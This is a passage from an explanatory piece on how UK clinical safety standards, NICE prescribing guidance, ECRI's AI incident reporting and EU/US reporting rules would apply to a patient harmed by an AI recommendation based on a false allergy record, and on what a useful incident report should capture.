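In England, the main duties come from two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a log of possible hazards, a written safety case and a suitably trained clinician to oversee the work. NHS England applied both standards to AI scribes in guidance published in April 2025. It also expects clinicians to check a scribe's output and warns NHS organisations that they may be liable for claims arising from using AI products.

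The standards apply more directly to the woman's case than the American or European AI rules do, because under them a hazard can come from the hospital's own data as well as from the software. Before switching the system on, a hospital that took DCB0160 seriously would consider what would happen if an allergy entry were wrong. But the standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate for allergy lists or require anyone to measure the actual rate. A hospital could enter "incorrect allergy status in record" in its hazard log, name the clinician's review as the safeguard and start using the system, even if the clinician has only the same record to review.

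Guidance for prescribers is more demanding. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, told clinicians to confirm a patient's drug allergies with the patient or their family before prescribing any drug. A British doctor who relied on the chart alone would have departed from this guidance, whatever the AI system recommended. The guideline isn't law, but a court would probably give it considerable weight. The woman could also use UK data protection law, which has the same duty of accuracy as the GDPR.

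If an AI scribe had written the false entry, the clinician who signed the note would be in the nurse's position. The manufacturer might share the blame if it knew that the scribe often got allergies wrong and had not said so. If the manufacturer had reported the problem and the hospital had ignored it, the hospital would probably bear more of the blame.

### What incident reports record

Someone has to report cases like this one before anybody can learn from them. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network in August 2026 to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving clinical AI. Pennic (2026) notes in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that the industry has no central system for tracking these events.

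ECRI also surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety or compliance at hospitals. Of these, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% were unsure, but the article is inconsistent about whether they were unsure if an error had occurred or if one had reached a patient. These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often the tools fail. The large number of unsure answers suggests that many hospitals have no reliable way to track AI errors.

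The woman's case might never reach the network. ECRI wants reports of incidents in which an AI tool introduced a risk, produced a hallucination or contributed to a medical error. Her case fits the last category, but staff may see only a wrong allergy entry and a prescribing error, and report it without mentioning the AI system. Cases in which the model invented something are easier to recognise as AI errors, so the collected reports would overstate the share of the harm for which models are responsible.

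Mandatory reporting can also miss harm caused by wrong records. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but this rule doesn't cover decision support that the law excludes from the definition of a device. European device law defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a fault in the manufacturer's information, and a model that correctly follows a false entry involves neither. The EU AI Act's definition is wider because it includes incidents that lead to serious harm indirectly. Under that Act, from 2028, a European hospital would have to report such an incident first to the developer and then to the authorities.

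Even a report filed promptly may not reveal the cause unless it preserves the record as the model read it. After the woman's reaction, a careful clinician would first correct her allergy entry. An investigator who opened the chart a week later would find a penicillin allergy and a recommendation for amoxicillin, and could easily conclude that the model had ignored the allergy. Record systems usually keep earlier versions of an entry, but the investigator has to look for them, and the systems may not show which notes the software selected for the model.

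The AI Act will require deployers to keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, which would help establish when events happened. But the Act explicitly requires logs to contain input data only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, so a hospital's logs could lawfully omit the allergy entry.

A useful report would therefore include the exact text the model received, its reply, the model version and the relevant record entries at the time. It would also state what was true of the patient and how anyone found out. In this case the woman's reaction revealed the truth, but a patient who gets a worse antibiotic because of a false allergy label may never have a reaction that prompts a report. ECRI or a regulator could easily require the first four items, since software can save them automatically. Finding out what was true requires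 someone to speak to the patient, and no AI rule in the three systems assigns that task to anyone.
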